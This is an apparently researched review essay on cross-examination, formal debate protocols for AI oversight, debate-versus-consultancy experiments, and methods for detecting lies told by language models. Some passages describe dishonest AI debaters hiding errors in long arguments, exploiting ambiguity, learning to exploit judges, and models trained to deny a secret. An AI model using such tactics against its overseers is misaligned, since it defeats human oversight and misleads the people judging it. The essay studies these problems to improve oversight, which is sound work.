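Defenders of cross-examination can reply that these experiments leave out its main purpose, which is to show that testimony conflicts with a document, an earlier statement or another witness. Lawyers don't expect jurors to spot a lie from a witness's face. Trial manuals teach lawyers to get the witness to repeat the claim without suspecting anything, stress its importance, and then read out the earlier statement that contradicts it. Interviewers who hold back evidence use much the same method, and their results are among the best in the field.

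Jurors do seem to pay attention to such conflicts. The Open University reports that jurors discussing whether witnesses were truthful considered whether an account contradicted itself, how well it fit other evidence and how much detail the witness could give. In a 1995 experiment, mock jurors were less likely to convict when a lawyer showed that an eyewitness had changed his account of a central detail of the crime, but not when he had changed a minor one.

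Skilled lawyers also adapt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*, a speech to advocates, says that every cross-examination involves circumstances no earlier cross-examiner has met. A script that treats every witness alike can't test that skill. The 1989 courthouse study, which used experienced lawyers, offers some evidence against relying on that skill, but its witnesses were mistaken rather than lying and may have had no contradictions to expose.

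This is the most plausible case for cross-examination, and researchers have barely tested it. The benefit would also depend on the evidence, as it does for an interviewer. A conflict with a bank record is strong grounds for doubt, much stronger than a conflict between two of the witness's own statements, because honest people also vary what they say from one telling to the next. Cross-examination can also cause that kind of inconsistency, as it did with the children who changed their correct answers when pressed.

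Jurors must also be able to judge the evidence that contradicts the witness, which may be easy with a bank record but harder with a scientific study. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a 2019 study in which judges, lawyers and mock jurors were largely insensitive to differences in the scientific quality of psychological evidence. In earlier research that Greathouse reviews, cross-examining the expert didn't help jurors tell valid from invalid science.

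## Formal models of when questions expose a liar

Cross-examination seems most promising when a lawyer can show that testimony conflicts with something jurors can check. Computer scientists and economists have tried to work out when a questioner can force a liar into such a conflict. Their models leave out nervousness and most other human weaknesses, so liars can be caught only if they lack information, computing power or reasoning ability. Some models include an opponent who wants to expose the lie, as in court, while in others a questioner works alone.

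### The debate premise

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The debate premise is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If it is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training systems to win debates should also train them to be honest. Irving and colleagues gave arguments for the premise but left it to be tested in each setting.

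Intuitively, a lie has to fit everything else that is true, and an opponent can choose which part of it to question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false one and asks her the same question about that half.

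| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice must now claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to much larger ranges. For the numbers up to a trillion, Bob would need only 40 choices, and the judge would still check a single number.

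"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places, because each debater raises the point that most damages the other's case.

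### What a limited judge could decide

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

If a single adviser gives this judge an answer and evidence for it, the judge can decide the problems in the class NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is very hard. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both players play perfectly. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe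 it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

A debate of two moves can settle a question that a single adviser can't easily settle, such as which of a courier's thousands of possible routes is shortest. Suppose the judge has time to measure only two routes. An adviser can show the judge a route of 47 kilometres, but the judge can't tell whether a shorter one exists. In a debate, Alice names a route, Bob names another, and Alice wins unless Bob's is shorter. If the shortest route is 45 kilometres and Alice names the one of 47, Bob can name the shorter one and win. If she names the shortest, Bob has no winning reply. Alice can therefore win only if *there is* a route such that, *for every* reply, the judge's measurements favour her.

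Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a polynomial number of alternations and a simple check at the end. Alice chooses at each "there is" and Bob at each "for every". Alice can always win if the answer is yes, and Bob can always win if it is no. The judge only performs the final check, so with perfect play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE.

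The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation with a million simple steps, that is about 23 bits (yes-or-no symbols).

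These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- The judge makes no mistake in the final check.
- The debaters want only to win, so they don't collude.
- The judge can see the facts that settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The assumption about hidden facts also limits what the theorem implies about human lies. Bob can expose Alice because he can work out the truth himself, but a police interviewer usually can't work it out, because the suspect may be the only person who knows what happened. An interviewer who holds back evidence is more like Bob, but only on the points the evidence covers.

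### Questioners without an opponent

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) models a questioner who can't verify any answer and has nobody to point out the lies. The questioner wants to accept applicants who meet certain conditions. Honest applicants answer truthfully, while liars ignore their true situation and try to guess a set of answers that will pass. Liars don't know the rule for passing, but they notice some patterns in the answers of people who have passed.

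In one of their examples, the questioner wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the questioner asks about each field directly, a liar may notice that successful applicants who say no to one field always say yes to the other two. A liar who follows that pattern is certain to succeed.

The questioner can instead ask whether applicants know three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economic history. In the model, scholars know a book only if they are interested in both of its fields. Someone interested in exactly two fields knows one book, and someone interested in all three knows all three books. Successful applicants say yes once or three times, so a liar can't infer one answer from another and has to notice how two answers together determine the third.

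The questioner can do even better with seven questions: the three about books, plus four that each fit only one of the acceptable combinations of interests. The table shows a liar's chance of passing, which depends on the most complicated pattern the liar can notice.

| Questions | No links between answers | One answer determines another | Two answers determine a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three about fields | 50% | 100% | 100% |
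| Three about books | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All seven | 3% | 33% | 100% |

Honest scholars who qualify always pass. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that if liars have any fixed limit on the patterns they can notice, their chance of passing falls to almost zero as the number of acceptable combinations grows. With six combinations, for example, a liar who notices only links between two answers has a 6 in 1,024 chance of passing ten well-chosen questions. The choice of questions matters more than their number. In another of their examples, adding a fourth question to a set of three raises the liar's chance from 75% to 80%.

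The model supports asking indirect questions whose answers fit together in ways a liar doesn't expect. Its liars fail because they don't know which answers fit together, so the questions place no extra burden on honest people, whereas demanding interview questions often do. But Glazer and Rubinstein's liars are limited in an unusual way, since they never ask themselves what the questions are for and can't copy a successful applicant. A liar who guessed that the questioner wanted people with several interests could pretend to be a legal historian and answer consistently. Liars who can notice complicated enough patterns always pass.

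Other questioners can check an answer. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) uses game theory to analyse the verifiability approach, in which an investigator looks for details that somebody could check. In its model, a speaker wants an acquittal and an investigator wants the truth. The investigator can spend resources to verify the statement, and verification is more reliable when the statement contains more detail. The speaker receives an extra penalty if convicted after making a false statement.

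A liar has to choose between a vague account, which investigators may distrust, and a detailed one, which they may check. Suppose investigators acquit 40% of people who give vague accounts, and everyone who gives a detailed account unless a check exposes it as false. If they check half of the detailed accounts, and a check exposes a false one 80% of the time, a liar who gives details goes free 60% of the time and should give them. If they check 90% of detailed accounts, a liar who gives details goes free only 28% of the time and should stay vague instead. The amount of detail is therefore informative only because investigators sometimes check it. This limits the method of counting checkable details without checking any, since liars who knew that nobody would check could add as many as they liked.

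In the working-paper version, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found that more reliable verification makes the speaker's statement more informative. Once the penalty for lying is above a certain minimum, making it harsher doesn't make the statement more informative. This may be because, as in other models of inspection, a harsher penalty deters some lies and so gives the investigator less reason to check.

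Better lie detection can also fail to help because liars may respond by lying more. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (2022) models a sender who chooses in advance how often to lie and a receiver who detects each lie with some probability. Suppose that a seller has 100 items, 30 of them good, and that customers will buy items described as good as long as at least half of those items are good. The seller can lie about 30 bad items. If customers start to detect a quarter of the lies, the seller can lie about 40, and 30 lies will still go undetected. Customers gain nothing until they detect more than four lies in seven, because at that point the seller is already lying about all 70 bad items and can't make up for further detection by lying more.

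In the usual laboratory study, the experimenter fixes the number of lies, so participants can't change how often they lie. A method that catches slightly more lies in an experiment might therefore achieve less against people who can decide how often to lie. The model is less relevant to a suspect with only one thing to hide.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent can expose a lie only by finding something wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that in trial debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

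In a simple example, Alice claims that a number N is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A computer can quickly establish that N is not prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find the two factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and N into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that Alice is right about. If he picks one that contains a factor, she can divide that range again.

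This is almost the same game as the one about counting primes. Bob won that game because he could work out the true count for each half. The theorem about PSPACE avoids the difficulty by assuming he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can then trust essentially only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. They had hoped a judge could trust many more, including conclusions whose full justification is far too long for anyone to write out.

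A judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which neither side can find a flaw, because many honest arguments are long too. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 separate steps. A dishonest critic can say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, which would leave only a 37% chance that all of them are right. If the real chance of error is 0.01% per step, the whole argument is 99% likely to be sound. To reject the critic's claim, the judge would have to tell whether each step is 99% or 99.99% certain.

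Barnes and Christiano didn't think that factoring would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge why a failure to find factors proves little. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about icebergs, for which they could build false arguments that looked like honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater assumes this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several substantial false assumptions, and the debater doesn't need to know which they are.

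Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for another kind of evasion, in which dishonest debaters sometimes made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their rules require saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A liar must therefore either settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction. Interviewers similarly get suspects to commit to an account by holding back evidence. The remedy doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the opponent still doesn't know what to ask about.

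### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed "doubly efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater needs only a manageable (polynomial) amount of time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, which makes precise the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

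Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for a mistake, and people judge only the step he disputes, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

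This works only if there is a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough for Alice to write out. She can't hide an error in steps she never spells out, but she also can't use a shortcut she is unable to explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an AI's reasoning that people can judge may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that small errors in those judgments don't add up to a different conclusion.

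### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes prover-estimator debate, in which Alice doesn't have to write everything out. She breaks her claim into a few smaller ones, and Bob states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat these steps with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

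Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains only by finding a claim on which he is badly wrong, but she has no better idea than he does where the error is, so she can't exploit his ignorance as she could in the earlier kind of debate.

To win with a true argument, Alice needs a stable one, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For example, the argument that a drug works because two thirds of studies found that it does is stable, since a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. A mathematical proof is unstable, because one wrong step can ruin it. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question that could come up. If she has only an unstable argument, she may lose even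 when she is right. False arguments still lose on average, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

The guarantee also covers only average results over many questions, so a particular lie may succeed. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires knowing the true answers, so in practice Bob would have to learn it through training. Three members of the paper's team found an error in the first version of the main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

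*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later removed some of these limits. It lets Bob win immediately if Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and doesn't need to know which claim is false.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and the majority actually don't, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too fragile. If the argument has five such levels, he catches a lie in at least about one debate in 1,000. This rate is low, but the complete argument would contain more than nine billion claims at the lowest level, and the debaters can repeat the debate. Honesty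 is the best strategy on every individual question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on the same arguments. When a conclusion depends on every one of many steps, there is no general shortcut for finding one bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might handle mathematical claims separately, by producing proofs that a computer can check.

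The opponent may not always be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They designed protocols for questioning a single system. One kind works when a small share of wrong answers can't change the conclusion. If that share is 5%, a false conclusion must involve errors in more than 5% of the human judgments behind it, and 60 random checks of those judgments would find at least one error about 95% of the time. The system also has to prove that it combined the judgments correctly. Another kind relies on special mathematical structure in the source of the answers. Earlier researchers had proved that no single-system method can work for every computation.

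Random checks therefore work against lies that require many false statements. A false alibi often requires few, since a suspect can describe a whole evening truthfully and lie about only ten minutes of it. Random checks of such a story would mostly turn up true details, so an investigator needs some other reason to ask about those ten minutes.

### Judges who make mistakes and debaters who have to learn

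A winning strategy is useful only if the debaters can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge from one verdict after another. The paper identifies problems that debaters can't learn to solve while competing, but can learn to solve with a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate.

They also examined what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. In ordinary versions of this kind of learning, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of the feedback. In debate, a few wrong verdicts can do much more damage. For some problems, if debaters would make at most ten mistakes with a perfect judge, each wrong verdict can cause further mistakes in proportion to that limit of ten. Human judges will certainly make some errors, which is a serious difficulty for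 training by debate. Cooperation doesn't obviously solve this, because it requires both debaters to want the judge to reach the truth, and debate uses an opponent to avoid relying on that.

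## Experiments in which people judge debates or question an adviser

The theorems about debate assume capable debaters and a judge who rarely errs, so researchers have also run debates with real people and working AI systems. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Like a police interviewer, the judge faces one speaker who knows more and may be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position.

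In a debate, an opponent who knows as much as the liar challenges the liar's claims. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, people should judge debates more accurately than consultancies, and the debater with the true answer should keep an advantage as both sides become more skilled. These experiments are the closest tests of that premise, but unlike in lie detection, the speakers argue about a story or a scientific fact instead of their own actions, so a judge can pick the right answer without deciding whether anyone is lying.

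### Questioning a copy of the opponent

*Writeup* describes trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

Debates in ordinary prose didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater often avoided committing to a definite answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with another question.

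The researchers then made debaters split their arguments into a few short claims, and narrowed each debate to one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. One argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. Its displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the ice and air together displace more. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest one attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

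To stop this, the researchers added the cross-examination rule, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The debater can do this about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increased. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, the rule also lets a limited judge settle a larger class of problems than ordinary debate does.

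A courtroom witness, by contrast, hears the whole cross-examination and can adjust each answer to what came before. Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and Christiano's team devised substitutes. In one, if a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, the two went back to the earlier claim, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. In another, which the team had not tried, a partner who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the same question.

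Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help but gave no accuracy figures, so their trials are better evidence of how liars evade questions than of how well cross-examination stops them. The team also expected some liars to stay vague or stall, and had already encountered obfuscated arguments, which later became its main worry.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

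Later experiments often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. Only the debaters read the story, which makes them experts on it. Because the story is fiction, judges can seldom work out the answer from what they already know.

The first experiments found that debate did not help people judge answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and support each argument with short excerpts from a story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and could click on an excerpt to see it in context. They did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. The writers in this experiment did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments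 in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with more skilled debaters and longer exchanges. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. Judges could comment and ask questions in every round, and they decided when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine.

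Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. With samples of that size, debate's true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after debate, with a somewhat different group of participants, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled.

Lying consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If consultants lied in half of the sessions, judges must have believed honest consultants about 88% of the time, so they were better at accepting truths than at rejecting lies, like most people in lie detection studies. Judges had plenty of opportunity to ask questions, since consultancies lasted four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Consultancies also revealed more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Yet in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get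 a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning drew out the right passage in some sessions, but judges had to know what to ask for without having read the story, whereas in a debate, an opponent who has read it can quote the passage.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to miss useful evidence less often, though dishonest debaters would presumably improve too.

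They also tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. In the consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 lied (87%) than when it was honest (74%), apparently because it lied badly. Doing well against a poor liar therefore doesn't show that a questioner could detect a good one.

### Whether the judge's questions help

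Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the value of the judge's questions more directly. They used stronger AI debaters, again with verified quotations from QuALITY stories, and 21 trained human judges. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant, and 88% with a debate.

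Judges were equally accurate whether they could question either debater between rounds or only read the finished debate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges raise whatever puzzled them most. AI judges did slightly worse when an AI questioner took part. A less informed judge's questions apparently add little when an informed opponent is already looking for weaknesses.

Questions may matter more when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that when an AI judge asked the questions, accuracy in consultancies increased with the number of rounds, as lying consultants became less persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of questions and found no significant difference between one round and three. It is therefore uncertain whether longer questioning helps, and both results come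 from AI questioners, which may be worse at questioning than people.

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears the case for the other answer, and the debaters respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps to separate the effects of these two differences, because in one of its conditions an AI judge had an adviser for each answer, but the advisers could not respond to each other.

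| QuALITY questions | One adviser | An adviser for each answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for almost the whole gain on the easier questions, but debate adds nearly four more points on the harder ones. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from somebody always presenting the true answer, which a suspect's interviewer can't arrange.

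### Skill, and the value of quotations

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debaters with the right answer keep their advantage as debaters improve. They made AI debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. Debaters with the right answer won more often than those with the wrong one, and this advantage grew with persuasiveness, so an AI judge's accuracy rose. Making consultants more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, because it improved their false arguments more than their true ones. These results support the debate premise, at least for questions about a text that the debaters can quote.

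In Khan and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge was less accurate than usual when debaters could only argue, and more accurate than usual when they could only quote. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also done best with excerpts alone. Khan and colleagues explain that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. A verified quotation can therefore help expose a false story, as fingerprints can when an interviewer holds them back, except that the opposing debater chooses when to reveal the quotation.

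Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested debate on nine sets of questions, some with a source text to quote and some without, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. AI systems filled every role. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But the researchers considered consultancy a weak comparison, because it makes the adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time, and they also had judges answer without any help. On the three tasks with a source text and verified quotations, all but the weakest judge were clearly more accurate with debate than without help. On the other tasks, debate gave suitable judges little or no advantage. The debater with the right answer still tended to win, but on the tasks without a text this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

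They also examined cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it had chosen itself, which was usually right. This is closer to how people use chatbots than having the adviser argue for an assigned answer. A mistaken adviser isn't lying, but the judge faces the same problem of deciding whether to believe it. Without an opponent, judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges noticed the wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

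### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two later experiments tested people on real-world questions, on which judges have their own opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies. It cited reference sources, and judges could question it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

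Rahman and colleagues also report the consultancy results according to whether the adviser was right and whether the judge had initially agreed. Adding up the sessions shows how well judges resisted a false argument:

| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right beforehand | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

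Advisers moved judges by more than 20 points in either direction, so the judges' questions didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Michael and colleagues' judges, who could see verified quotations, rejected 60% of the false arguments. These judges did better, as expected, but the studies differ in too many ways to credit the quotations with the whole difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and the debaters had no source text that the judges lacked. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject.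 Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The 16-point gain is inflated because the debate group began well below chance. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to be sure that the final scores really differ. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and improved from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Combining all three groups gives an increase from about 48% to 59%, which is a more believable estimate of the effect of reading a debate. Discussing the debate with others afterwards added almost nothing.

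The table shows the accuracy of human judges in the experiments that compared debate with consultancy.

| Experiment | Debaters | Evidence judges saw | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 78% | 88% |
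| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments without a source text | 49% | 58% |

Debate leads by about ten points in every row except the one with GPT-4. Overall accuracy depends much more on the task and the evidence. Accuracy in the first three rows is also partly due to the judges' training or practice, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges each read a single debate.

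AI judges benefited less. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the other two 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise of debate. But the pattern reversed when the groups contained different models, so it probably reflects how identical judges influence one another more than any general advantage of lies.

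Nearly all of these experiments used AI debaters that had not been trained for debate. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. They also cite an experiment in which training improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge who does well against today's debaters may do worse against debaters that have practised on that judge.

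### AI systems as judges of human lies

AI systems might replace human judges if they could recognise lies better than people do. Researchers at Michigan State University tested whether they can, in the experiments where an AI accused most honest speakers of lying. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports 12 experiments with more than 19,000 "AI participants". All of them were the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing different characters, so the large sample is evidence of how consistently that model behaved, not of how well AI systems in general detect lies.

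The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends. It judged 71.7% of those statements true, a higher share than human judges usually do. When students were questioned about cheating, it classified more than three quarters of them as liars. The researchers also tested it on interviews that people had judged with more than 70% accuracy, and set the share of liars to a realistic level. The model's accuracy fell to 15.9%, as expected when nearly everyone is classified as a liar but few people are lying.

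This result matters for the argument about questioning because good questions had already produced answers that people could use to identify the liars. The model drew the wrong conclusions from those answers. But Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and far more capable ones now exist. The experiments show the risk of using an untested model as a judge, but provide little evidence about what current models can do.

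### Asking a language model whether it lied

Language models can also lie. Researchers usually count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, which is hard to establish. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically.

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way of questioning language models that has no obvious human equivalent. After a suspect statement, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise the pattern of answers that follows a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that when models were lying to achieve a goal, the method scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth 76% of the time. The method also showed some promise on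 kinds of lies that the classifier had not seen in training.

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, retested the method in June 2026 and compared it with three others, one of which was new. For the new method, they asked the model, "Did you lie in the last message?", and trained a classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity as it answered yes or no. This activity consists of the numbers the model computes while choosing its next word.

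The researchers built the probe's training examples by instructing models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that they hadn't. "No" could therefore follow either an honest statement or a lie, so the probe had to use some difference between the two besides the answer alone.

They tested the methods on two kinds of lying. In the first, they instructed the model to give false answers to trivia questions that it could answer correctly. In the second, they trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind of model, for example, believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The table gives the median accuracy on these models, with lies and truths weighted equally. The column for instructed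 lies gives results for the same models before the extra training.

| Method | What it reads | Lies by instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a further question | Internal activity during the statement | 85% | 52% |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in 50 answers | 85% | 50% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal activity at the yes or no | 81% | 65% |

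The model answered a direct question about the secret with a denial, so an interviewer who relied on its words would have believed the lie. The model's activity at the follow-up answer contained some information that its words did not. Questioning therefore gave researchers a useful moment to take a measurement, much as a polygraph examiner's questions do, but the model's replies didn't reveal the lie.

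Asking about the lie also helped only in the harder test, which used trained lies. There, the probe that read the follow-up answer did 13 points better than the probe that read the original statement. With instructed lies, it did slightly worse. The two probes were also trained on different examples, so the question may not account for all of the gain.

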